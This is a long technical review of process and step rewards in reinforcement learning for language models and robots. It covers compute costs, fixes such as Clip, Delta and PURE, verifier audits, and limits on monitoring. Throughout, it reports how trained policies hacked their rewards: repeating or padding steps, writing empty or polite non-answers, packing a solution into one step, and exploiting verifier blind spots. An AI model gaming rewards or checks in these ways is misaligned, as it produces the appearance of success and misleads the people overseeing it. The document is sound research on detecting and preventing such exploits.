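Building the prover-based verifier of Setlur and colleagues takes roughly as much computation as it saves over four or five 2B runs. Generating the labels alone takes more than one run saves. Each run saves about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. A language model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, and about six for each token it trains on. The labels required six million completions, which would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations at 256 tokens each from a 2-billion-parameter prover. Fine-tuning the 9-billion-parameter verifier took 20,000 iterations with 32 partial solutions each, which adds about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations at 256 tokens per partial solution.

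The savings would therefore cover the compute used to build the verifier only on the fifth run of this size. The token counts are assumed to be half the maximum answer length, and shorter texts would reduce that compute. If the baseline used a learned ORM, the compute used to train the ORM should be added to the baseline's total.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Singh and colleagues tested whether the benefits of step rewards justify the extra computation. In November 2026 they published results from 1,668 training runs on six small models, having specified their main comparisons in writing before each study. They compared methods after the same number of updates, the same number of generated tokens and the same training time. They evaluated each run at its budget limit instead of choosing the best checkpoint.

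Their main step reward uses no trained verifier. A program cuts each answer at five points, has the policy finish it several times from each cut, and rewards each part according to how much it changes the share of completions that reach the right answer. With four completions per cut, the policy writes 20 completions for every answer, and these make up 91% of all generated tokens.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, this reward led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. But within the same token budget it allowed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for GRPO, and ended 14.3 points behind. The same comparison with twelve new seeds gave these differences from GRPO, in percentage points:

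| Completions per cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The loss is smaller when measured in time, because graphics cards can generate many completions at once and the policy does not train on them. An update with four completions per cut still took about 3.8 times as long as a GRPO update, so it had to be more than 3.8 times as efficient to save time. A test of the update's direction and noise suggested that it was only about 1.56 times as efficient.

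These comparisons stop early, when the run with the step reward has used up its tokens. In a further study with longer answers, the team trained four versions for as long as GRPO needed to use its whole budget. None of them beat GRPO, though the version with one completion per cut was only 1.1 points behind, a difference that could be due to chance.

The team also trained a small critic that predicts success from the policy's internal activations. This critic is closer to a learned verifier and needs no extra tokens. Using its predictions as a baseline gained 0.7 points with the same number of tokens. But fitting the critic added 23–24% to training time, and with the same training time this version was 0.7 points behind GRPO. Rewarding changes in the critic's predictions left the policy 1.2 points behind.

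These experiments do not test PRIME, PURE or a process advantage verifier. They cover short answers and mostly models of at most 4 billion parameters, and a verifier trained once can avoid the need to generate completions repeatedly. Counting all the computation does not always favour the success reward either. Singh and colleagues note that VinePPO, which also scores steps by generating completions from them, reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the clock time. Its baseline was PPO, and it also used a different training recipe.

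The same team found a more efficient method that left the reward unchanged. Before each update, a small critic picked problems that the policy was likely to solve about half the time. On two of the six models, this reached GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens and 85–87% of the training time. On the one model they trained for twice as long, the lead had mostly disappeared by the end.

### Other positive and null results

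Step rewards look better when checking a step takes almost no compute. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and checked its calculations against those in reference solutions. After 580 steps, rewarding the share of correct steps gave 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for rewarding the final answer alone. The scoring doesn't require a large model, so almost any real speed-up in training would save more compute than the scoring uses.

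But a mixture of 10% step reward and 90% final-answer reward reached only 49.3% accuracy, worse than either reward alone. The two rewards may conflict, or results may vary a lot between runs by chance. The paper gives only one accuracy figure per condition. On a sample of 45 questions, the reasoning was valid less often after training on step reward alone (22%) than after training on final-answer reward (40%).

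Graded scores have a weaker record. *PRPO* (2026), which introduces its own way of combining step scores with final results, finds that rewarding each answer with its average step score usually does worse than GRPO on AIME 2024 and 2025. This agrees with the comparisons by Liu and colleagues.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports a broader failure. The researchers divided answers into steps in several ways and scored the steps with language-model judges, rules for matching intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these designs helped at any of the three model sizes or on either dataset. Signals that looked plausible for linear algebra differed substantially from those needed for logical inference. The paper is about another method and reports this result in an appendix. Other teams may have dropped step rewards without reporting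 it, in which case the published savings factors overstate what a typical attempt would achieve.

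## Exploits that come from adding up step rewards, and rewards that prevent them

A policy can exploit step rewards even when the verifier makes no serious mistakes. Suppose a verifier gives each correct line of the cookie problem a score of 0.9, and the training reward is the sum of these scores. The three-line solution earns 2.7. If the policy writes "8 × 12 = 96 cookies" ten more times before the last line, it earns 11.7. Each repeated line is true and the final answer is right, so neither the verifier nor an exact checker would find an error. The robot that earns more by waiting near its target exploits the same flaw.

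### A model that learned to write empty steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on math problems. A right answer earned a reward of 5, and each step also earned its score from a process reward model (PRM), which was at most 1. Six extra steps scoring 0.9 each would therefore earn more than a right answer.

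Solutions grew much longer during training, with many more steps. In one sample, a problem asking for the tenth term of a sequence, the policy began with outline lines such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", each scoring above 0.9. It then added many steps containing only a single word or an emoji. The return reached 146, which requires at least 142 steps even if the answer was right.

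The PRM gave the filler low scores, including 0.13 for a step containing only the word "nothing", but every score above zero still raised the total reward. The scores may have been above zero because the PRM learned from hard labels like those of *Math-Shepherd*. Under such labels, an empty line counts as a good step because it does not stop the completer from finishing the problem.

Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, whereas training on the success reward alone raised it to 30.6%.

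### Why length penalties did not suffice

A fixed penalty for each step can be too small to stop repetition or so large that it penalizes sound steps. With a penalty of 0.5, a repeated line that scores 0.9 still earns 0.4 each time. A penalty of 0.9 would stop the repetition, but a sound step that scores 0.7 would then lose 0.2, which discourages the policy from showing its work. The formula in the paper's appendix makes the penalty grow with the step number. If the penalty is 0.02 times the step number, a line that scores 0.9 still earns a positive reward through the 44th step.

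Averaging the step scores has a different weakness, because repeating a high-scoring step raises the average. Two steps with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 average 0.70, and eight more copies of the better step raise the average to 0.86.

Gao and colleagues tested both remedies, the length penalty and the average, on padded versions of a solution to a problem about baseball cards. They added empty steps at the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the last sentence. The length penalty gave solutions with the first two kinds of padding a higher return than the original. With enough copies of the last sentence, both remedies gave the padded solution a higher return.

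They also tried standardizing the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, but any step with an above-average score still earns a positive reward. Accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes through the data to 12.4% after five, so a short trial run would have missed the failure.

### Clip and Delta

The paper proposes two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

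Clip reward = min(score − η, 0)

Delta rewards each step except the last two with its score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets 0 because the success reward already covers it.

The table applies both to a four-step solution with a weak third step and a threshold of 0.7. The success reward is left out.

| Step | Score | Clip | Delta | Delta, summed from this step | Clip then Delta, summed from this step |
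|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Clip, repeating a line that scores 0.9 adds no reward, and a filler step that scores 0.12 subtracts 0.58 from the total reward. The policy can also avoid penalties by writing fewer steps, but the large reward for a right answer discourages this.

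With Delta, the intermediate scores cancel and the total equals the first step's score, so it cannot exceed 1 however long the solution gets. This resembles potential-based shaping, but the subtraction is reversed, so the shaping theorem does not apply. As the fifth column shows, the rewards from any step to the end sum to that step's own score, so each step gets credit only for itself, as it does with a process advantage verifier.

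Delta alone still gives the policy a small incentive to delay ending its solution. The last line earns only the success reward, but if the policy first writes another line that scores 0.9, it earns 0.9 and can still earn the success reward. Adding Clip removes this incentive because no step can then earn more than 0.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy, most likely answer | Accuracy, sampled answers |
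|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Success reward only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus an outcome reward model's score | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus step scores, after one pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus step scores with both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The repairs clearly prevented the collapse. It is less certain that the repaired step scores added anything to the success reward. Combining the two beat the success reward alone by 0.9 points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems, which could be chance. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six, the combination beat the success reward by an average of 0.4 points when the model gave its most likely answer and by 1.2 points when it sampled. Sampled accuracy improved on every model, so the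 gain is probably real, but it is small.

### Valuing a step by the worst later score

PURE, the method of Cheng and colleagues, uses the minimum of the step rewards instead of their sum. When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often rate each solution by its worst step, since a single mistake can spoil the answer. Training on the sum optimizes a different objective, and PURE is meant to make training match the way solutions are chosen.

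PURE finds the step with the lowest score. That step and every step before it get the lowest score as their value. Steps after it get 0, because they can no longer change the minimum. In this example, as in PURE, the verifier can give negative scores:

| Step | Score | Sum from this step | PURE's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3, the mistake | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
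| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards gives the first step a large reward even though the solution goes wrong two steps later. If the minimum is used instead, every step up to and including the mistake gets the same negative value. Writing more good steps cannot raise the minimum, so repetition no longer increases the reward. However, credit is less precise, because the two correct opening steps are penalized for the mistake in the third.

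To avoid rewriting the training code, PURE changes the step rewards and then adds them up as usual:

new reward of step i = score_i · exp(−score_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−score_j / T)

The fraction is a weight that is largest for the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the setting in the main experiments, the third step in the example gets 99.99% of the weight. The new rewards are then almost exactly 0, 0, −0.6 and 0, and adding them from each step onwards gives the last column of the table. If two steps score −0.6 and −0.5, they get 73% and 27% of the weight, and the new rewards add up to −0.57. In a shorter test, T = 0.1 gave higher average accuracy than 0.01 or 1.

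A solution from the team's training runs shows why summing step rewards causes problems. The policy had to rotate a complex number around a point. It wrote three steps planning the solution and six steps carrying it out, with some errors. The sums were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the three planning steps and negative for all six solution steps. Updating the policy on these sums makes it more likely to plan and less likely to carry out the solution.

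### Faster learning, then a collapse

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on the human labels of PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed step rewards, training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Training with summed rewards also collapsed at step 25 in a run that used exact answers for a tenth of the problems.

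Runs with minima stayed stable for the first 200 steps. They reached the same accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, in about 30% of the steps that training on exact answers needed. The run that used only the PRM had half the learning rate of the run with exact answers, so a higher learning rate cannot explain its speed. The paper compares minima with plain sums but does not test Clip or Delta, so it does not show which fix is best.

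When the PRM was the only reward, the improvement did not last. At step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The team saw reward hacking in every PRM-only run and concluded that taking the minimum delays it but cannot prevent it.

### Planning without solving, one giant step, and empty answers

The team describes three exploits with different causes. In the first, the policy plans a solution without carrying it out. Asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, one policy wrote seven steps about which identities to use. It ended by saying to add up the results "to arrive at the final numerical value", but never calculated one. The PRM gives planning steps high scores because they contain no errors, and adding up those scores produces large advantages.

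In the second exploit, the policy writes the whole solution as one step. It can do this by leaving out blank lines, because the training code splits steps there. The exploit works because one version of PURE used the other answers' average reward per step as a baseline and subtracted it once for each step. If that average is 0.1 and two answers each have a total process reward of 0.5, the subtraction leaves 0.4 for an answer with one step and 0 for an answer with five. The final version computes the baseline per token and divides by the maximum answer length, so the number of steps no longer matters.

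The third exploit, and the most common when the PRM is the only reward, is to write nothing useful. The policy answers "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that step, so the score doesn't reflect whether a solution follows. A polite opening line contains no error, so it gets a high score. Cheng and colleagues therefore consider this exploit inevitable with such PRMs. They suggest adding exact answers, or using verifiers that write out an analysis before they judge.

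Taking the minimum of the step rewards probably adds to the problem, because it gives the policy a reason to write fewer steps, unlike a sum, which encourages more. If each step independently has a 95% chance of a good score, every step in a ten-step solution scores well only about 60% of the time, compared with 95% for a one-step solution.

### Exact answers for a tenth of the problems

The team's remedy is to check the final answer on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and rely on the PRM for the rest. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks:

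| Starting model | Before training | Exact answers only | PRM only | PRM plus 10% exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Most of the mixture's lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from the small AMC23 benchmark, but the mixture also did best on the other two models. On Qwen2.5-7B, it beat exact answers by 4 to 5.2 points on four of the five benchmarks and tied on the fifth, so a lucky score on one benchmark does not explain that result.

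The mixture can still fail. When the team doubled the weight of the process rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Before step 361, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones, which did no harm. Then some answers that the exact checker marked as correct also became highly repetitive and ran into the length limit. Rewarding these answers trained the policy to repeat itself, and accuracy collapsed within five updates.

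Neither verifier could stop this. The exact checker checks only the final answer, and the PRM's training data contained no such repetition. The researchers tried using a program that detects repeated text to give a reward of 0 to repetitive answers that the checker had marked correct. The policy then learned to repeat the same content in different words, which the program did not detect.

### Later tests of PURE

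In 2026, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reran PURE's method on the same three starting models, with three random seeds each and larger, 14-billion-parameter verifiers. With a verifier trained on the human labels of PRM800K, reward hacking occurred on all three models, even when exact answers covered 10% of the data. Training on this verifier alone collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where adding exact answers made the collapse happen earlier. After the collapse, the policies wrote blank or nearly blank answers, and the verifier gave these an aggregated reward of about 0.65.

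These runs cast doubt on the 10% mixture as a general safeguard. The paper suggests that a different balance between the two rewards, or exact answers for more problems, might work better.

A second verifier was harder to exploit. It was trained on the same solutions without their labels, using a language model's probabilities that each step was correct. Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed all 532 iterations with this verifier and showed no reward hacking. Qwen2.5-7B still exploited it, but at around iteration 100 instead of 30, and did so by writing one correct step and then stopping.

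To find the reason, the researchers trained a third verifier with ordinary supervised learning on labels produced by the second. The policy exploited this one too, by packing a full solution into one long step. The empty answers did not return, so they seem to depend more on the labels in PRM800K than on how the verifier learns from them. Every run used PURE's minimum, so the choice of verifier can matter as much as the rule for combining its scores.

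Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, used PURE's verifier to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base without known answers. Accuracy on MATH rose from 53.1% to 55.2% by step 20, then fell to 0% at about step 40. With two verifiers from another project, accuracy also collapsed, to 2.2% and 0%. These runs test the verifiers and may not test PURE's minimum, but they fit the earlier finding that a PRM is a dangerous reward when nothing else checks the result.

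The policies in these tests have at most 7 billion parameters. A stronger policy might rely less on exploits because it can earn high scores without them, or it might find exploits sooner.

### Averages can be exploited in both directions

Averaging the step scores limits the total but still leaves an incentive to change the number of steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a 14-billion-parameter verifier that explains its judgement of each step. One of their rewards gave 40% of the weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to the verifier's final verdict. If one of a solution's five steps is wrong, the share is 80%. Splitting each of the four correct steps in two raises the share to 89% without fixing the mistake.

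The policy learned to do this. It solved one problem in 19 steps at update 80 but took 39 steps at update 270, with simple additions spread over several lines. This reward design gave the lowest accuracy of the four the team compared.

Another of their designs had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step a reward of 1 divided by the number of steps in the solution, subtracted the mean over all steps in the group, and added up the results. If a group contains a correct one-step solution and a correct five-step one, the first has a single step reward of 1 and the second has five of 0.2, so the mean over the six steps is 0.33. The short solution then totals 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, and the long one totals 1 − 5 × 0.33, or about −0.67. The policy learned to put everything in a single step, as it did with PURE's first baseline.

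*ProcessThinker* (2026), which trains models to reason about video, uses a reward designed to guard against both exploits. It averages the step scores, adds a bonus that grows with the number of steps up to a fixed limit, and penalizes answers that have too few steps or shallow steps that only satisfy the format.

### Rewarding only new progress

A different approach rewards a step only if it gets further than all earlier steps. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures the probability the model assigns to the known right answer after each step, and rewards a step for raising this probability above its previous high. Suppose the log-probability of the answer starts at −2.0 and is −1.5, −1.8, −1.5 and −0.5 after the next four steps. The rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 1.0. The third step gets no reward because it only brings the log-probability back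 to the level it reached after the first step.

The total reward can never exceed the distance from the starting level to the highest one, so repeating steps or going back and forth earns no extra reward. The agent that rode its bicycle in circles would have earned nothing for approaching the goal again unless it got closer than before. However, the method needs a known answer for every training problem, and a policy could still earn a reward by raising that answer's probability without sound reasoning.

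*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) trained policies with two ordinary kinds of step verifier. The policies wrote long, repetitive answers, and their reward rose quickly as accuracy fell. Training remained stable with the paper's alternative, which ties each step's reward to the final outcome and so also needs final results.

Agents can also waste steps. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with GRPO and added a process reward for each turn. The process reward encouraged useful habits, such as inspecting the footage and reconsidering a decision, but when its weight was fixed, the agent eventually overused them. It kept calling tools to gather evidence and often never committed to a result. It reached the interaction limit in 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3% when training used only the outcome reward. After update 30, the process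 reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

The researchers reduced the problem by lowering the weight on the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. Later updates depended only on the outcome, so extra tool calls no longer earned reward by themselves. The agent reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than with the fixed weight, even though training had stopped rewarding those habits directly.

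## Exploits of the verifier's mistakes, and how to catch them

Clip, Delta and PURE's minimum keep a policy from earning reward by repeating steps, but they do not help when the verifier overrates the steps or the whole attempt. A verifier can score almost every ordinary attempt correctly and still fail in training, because training changes which attempts the policy makes.

### How a rare mistake becomes common

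Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts at the ketchup task. It succeeds in 300 and clearly fails in 690. In the other ten, the bottle stands behind the target but looks well placed from the camera's angle. The verifier scores real successes 0.8, clear failures 0.1 and these ten 1.0. If a score above 0.5 counts as a success, the verifier classifies 99% of the attempts correctly.

Suppose each update multiplies the probability of each kind of attempt by e to the power of its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This is simpler than SAC or GRPO, but like them it shifts probability toward higher-scoring attempts.

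| Updates | Real successes | Lookalikes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 0.32 |
| 6 | 87% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 17 | 50% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 40 | 1% | 99% | 1.00 |

The average score rises throughout, while real success rises at first and then collapses. If the lookalikes had scored 0.7, real successes would have come to outnumber them, even with the same number of verifier mistakes.

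Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors. They cite *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which planted errors in the checker for arithmetic problems. When the word "python" triggered a false acceptance, accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

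A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, because no behaviour triggers them reliably. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones at random, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.7, so learning slows but still goes in the right direction. Policies vary in how much random error they tolerate. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

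A verifier can also become less accurate as the policy improves, because better-written wrong answers are harder to spot. In one test outside reinforcement learning, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

### Robots that almost finish

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, saw this kind of failure on Assemble-Nut, a simulated task in which a robot arm must pick up a nut and fit it over a peg. The only reward was a vision-language model's yes-or-no judgement of success, rather than a progress score. Across five runs, the predicted reward rose, but the robot never completed the task.

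The model often classified attempts as successful when the arm had only picked up the nut. Picking up a nut is much easier than fitting it over a peg, so the policy could find the false reward long before it could earn the real one.

Lee and colleagues show similar mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data. It gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had left a drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened it. It also gave 5 to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down. Its description of the first video included the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, though the video doesn't clearly show either. The researchers suggest that the model fills gaps in the video with what usually happens in such a task. If so, it would be especially likely to overrate a failed attempt that starts normally.

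Robots trained with this model's scores had success rates of only 10% on the monkey task and 45% on the drawer task, compared with 50% and 80% with RoboReward-8B. The two models' average errors on RoboRewardBench were much closer, at 0.91 and 0.67 points on the five-point scale. An average error gives every test video equal weight, but a policy in training can return to the same misjudged situation hundreds of times.

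### An experiment with an exactly known reward

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a program can compute the true reward, which most studies of reward hacking have to estimate. The task uses gates, which are lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's tool calls. A gate's decision depends on ten features of the call, such as the tool, the user's role and whether a message contains passwords. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. A language model receives a call, the rules and the decision, and writes a short explanation.

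A good explanation cites the features that settled the decision and no others. For each decision, the program finds every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that fixes the decision whatever the values of the rest, with none to spare. Precision P is the share of the cited features that belong to any such reason. Recall R is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers, counting the reason it covers best. The true reward is

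2PR / (P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong statement of the decision. For example, one explanation cited eight features, of which three mattered. With P = 0.375 and R = 1, its true reward was 0.55. This is one graded score per explanation, not a progress score for each step, but it does judge the reasons as well as the verdict.

The team made seven faulty verifiers and measured two properties of each:

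- The selection error is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two attempts. It leaves out pairs with equal true rewards and counts a tie in the verifier's scores as half an error.
- The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the average true reward. A positive gap means that the verifier overrates attempts on average.

Suppose a verifier scores four ketchup videos:

| Video | True reward | Verifier's score |
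|---|---|---|
| Bottle in place | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Bottle held over the target | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Wrong bottle in place | 0 | 0.80 |
| Nothing touched | 0 | 0.10 |

Five pairs have different true rewards, and the verifier gets one of them wrong, so the selection error is 0.2. The signed gap is +0.26. The selection error leaves out the comparison between the wrong bottle and the untouched one because both have a true reward of 0. But in a group of failed attempts, this verifier would train the robot to fetch the wrong bottle. An audit should therefore also look at large score differences between equally bad attempts.

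The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each verifier for 150 updates. The exact program scored the same explanations without influencing training. The average true reward started at 0.731, and the last column gives its final value in each run.

| Verifier | Fault | Selection error | Signed gap | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
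| Sufficiency | Does not penalize irrelevant features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Random noise, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
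| Language-model judge | Uses a model to find the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier checks only whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision, so an explanation that cites every feature always passes. In the first run, the trained reward ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, but the explanations shrank from 65 words to 57, so a monitor that tracked only length would have missed the extra features.

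The outcome-only verifier failed for another reason. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all the scores in a group were equal and 137 of the 150 updates gave no training signal.

### Overrating and random noise

Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that verifiers that overrate do 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrate, for the same amount of misranking reaching the policy. The estimate adjusts for updates in which all scores were equal, which were a third to half of the updates in the sufficiency runs and none in the noise runs. Without the adjustment, the two faults did about equal damage in these experiments. Compared with exact training, sufficiency lowered true reward by 0.20 and 0.23, and 15% noise lowered it by 0.19 and 0.22.

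The difference between the two faults was clearer in a repetition with different training software, where 15% noise lowered performance by about 0.02 and sufficiency lowered it by about 0.08. Under the sufficiency fault, padding earned more reward every time, so the policy learned to pad, whereas random misreadings rewarded no particular habit. The noisy verifier also scored explanations lower than they deserved, so its reward did not overstate the policy's success.

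The judge, Claude Haiku, did no measurable harm, although the researchers expected the policy to exploit its high scores. At the start of training, it gave an average score of 0.884 when the true average was 0.731. But it rarely misordered two explanations, and training compared each explanation with the rest of its group, so adding the same amount to every score would have changed nothing.

This was a single run, and the judge only identified the features that an explanation cited. The rest of the calculation stayed exact. Judges that do more can fail badly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a judge tended to accept generic opening phrases, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:".

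The gate experiments used models of at most about 4 billion parameters and one kind of task. The damage replicated in direction but not in size. Ten sufficiency runs with the second training software lost between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 with the original software, and only seven of the ten losses exceeded two standard errors. Five planned attempts to explain the difference in size failed. For the first set of runs, the researchers did the audit behind these selection errors after training, so only the later runs test whether the audit predicts the outcome.

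### Weak verifiers, strong verifiers and incomplete rubrics

Many tasks have no exact check, so developers use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a language model marks as met or unmet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Each answer received one graded score. Three frontier models served as a separate panel.

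Before training, the weak verifier wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the scientific ones, while the strong one did so for about 5% of each. To track exploitation, the team looked at criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 updates earlier, and measured the share that all three panel models rejected:

| Verifier | Medical | Science |
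|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, most of the weak verifier's new credits were for criteria that the answers did not meet. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450.

The kinds of mistake hardly changed during training. The verifiers accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, and treated a related topic as the right one. The policy exploited the verifiers by producing more answers that benefited from these existing mistakes.

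The strong verifier only partly solved the problem. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, so adding material usually raised the score. The rubrics were also incomplete, so even a verifier that applied them perfectly would still reward the wrong answers. Each configuration had only one training run, and the panel could miss some of the same errors as the verifiers.

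### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask whether the data that training already produces could expose wrong answers that the verifier accepts. They assume a fixed verifier that scores each answer 0 or 1 and never rejects a right answer.

Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers and 30% of those are wrong. The policy is then right 42% of the time. If acceptance rises to 80% and the wrong share to 60%, the policy's reward goes up, but it is right only 32% of the time. The outcome depends on the share of accepted answers that are wrong at the start. In one of the paper's small simulations, correctness kept rising when that share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

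No monitor can tell from the training record alone whether the verifier is accepting wrong answers. The proof compares two worlds with the same policy, verifier and random numbers, where every accepted answer is right in the first world but some are wrong in the second. Training depends only on the verifier's verdicts, not on whether the answers are actually right, so it produces the same answers, rewards and updates in both worlds. A monitor that sees only this record must therefore raise alarms equally often in both.

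The same argument rules out a guaranteed fix. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of answer from the policy, only one of which is right, and we can't tell which from the record. An update that makes one kind rarer helps if that kind is wrong and does harm if it is right. This also applies to penalties that keep the policy close to its starting point.

The result concerns monitors that know nothing about the task beyond the record. A person who reads the attempts also knows, from outside the record, that "Happy Birthday." does not solve an equation. Sudden repetition also looks suspicious because of outside knowledge.

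Checking whether even some answers are true removes the limit. Moya and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace digits according to given rules. Their verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits. At the end of training with ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of all its answers were correct.

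They then audited accepted answers and added a correction that makes the detected errors less likely. The correction leaves out any component that would change the overall acceptance rate. If that rate stays the same, every percentage point that wrong answers lose goes to right ones. Auditing every accepted answer gave 97.2% correctness, and auditing a random quarter gave 95.2%. The starting policy already produced many right answers and the errors were all of one kind, so auditing a quarter may not be enough on a real task.

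### Testing the verifier before training

Auditing a verifier for selection error doesn't require a policy. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote six explanations for each of 60 decisions. One cited the right features, one cited half of them, one cited all features, one cited none, one cited only irrelevant features, and one gave the wrong decision. Scoring these 360 texts takes far less work than a training run. A similar set for the ketchup robot would include videos of hovering, a wrong bottle, a blocked view, and a drop just after placement.

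If the test finds false successes, a developer can sometimes repair the verifier's instructions. Gumbsch and colleagues cut each of 3 to 10 demonstrations into clips that end at different points, so that most clips show unfinished work. A second model proposes new wording, and the program keeps it if it raises

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The score gives little weight to accepting real successes because false successes do much more damage. As a result, an instruction that rejects every clip scores 1.00, while one that accepts every success and wrongly accepts 2% of unfinished clips scores only 0.99. The team repeats the search several times and keeps the best result, but this solves the problem only if at least one search finds an instruction that wrongly accepts less than 1% of unfinished clips. Robots trained with the tuned instructions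 did better than those trained with the other prompted reward models in the comparison, and the tuning adds no computation during training. But expert demonstrations contain few real failures, so they may not show how the instruction handles a wrong object.

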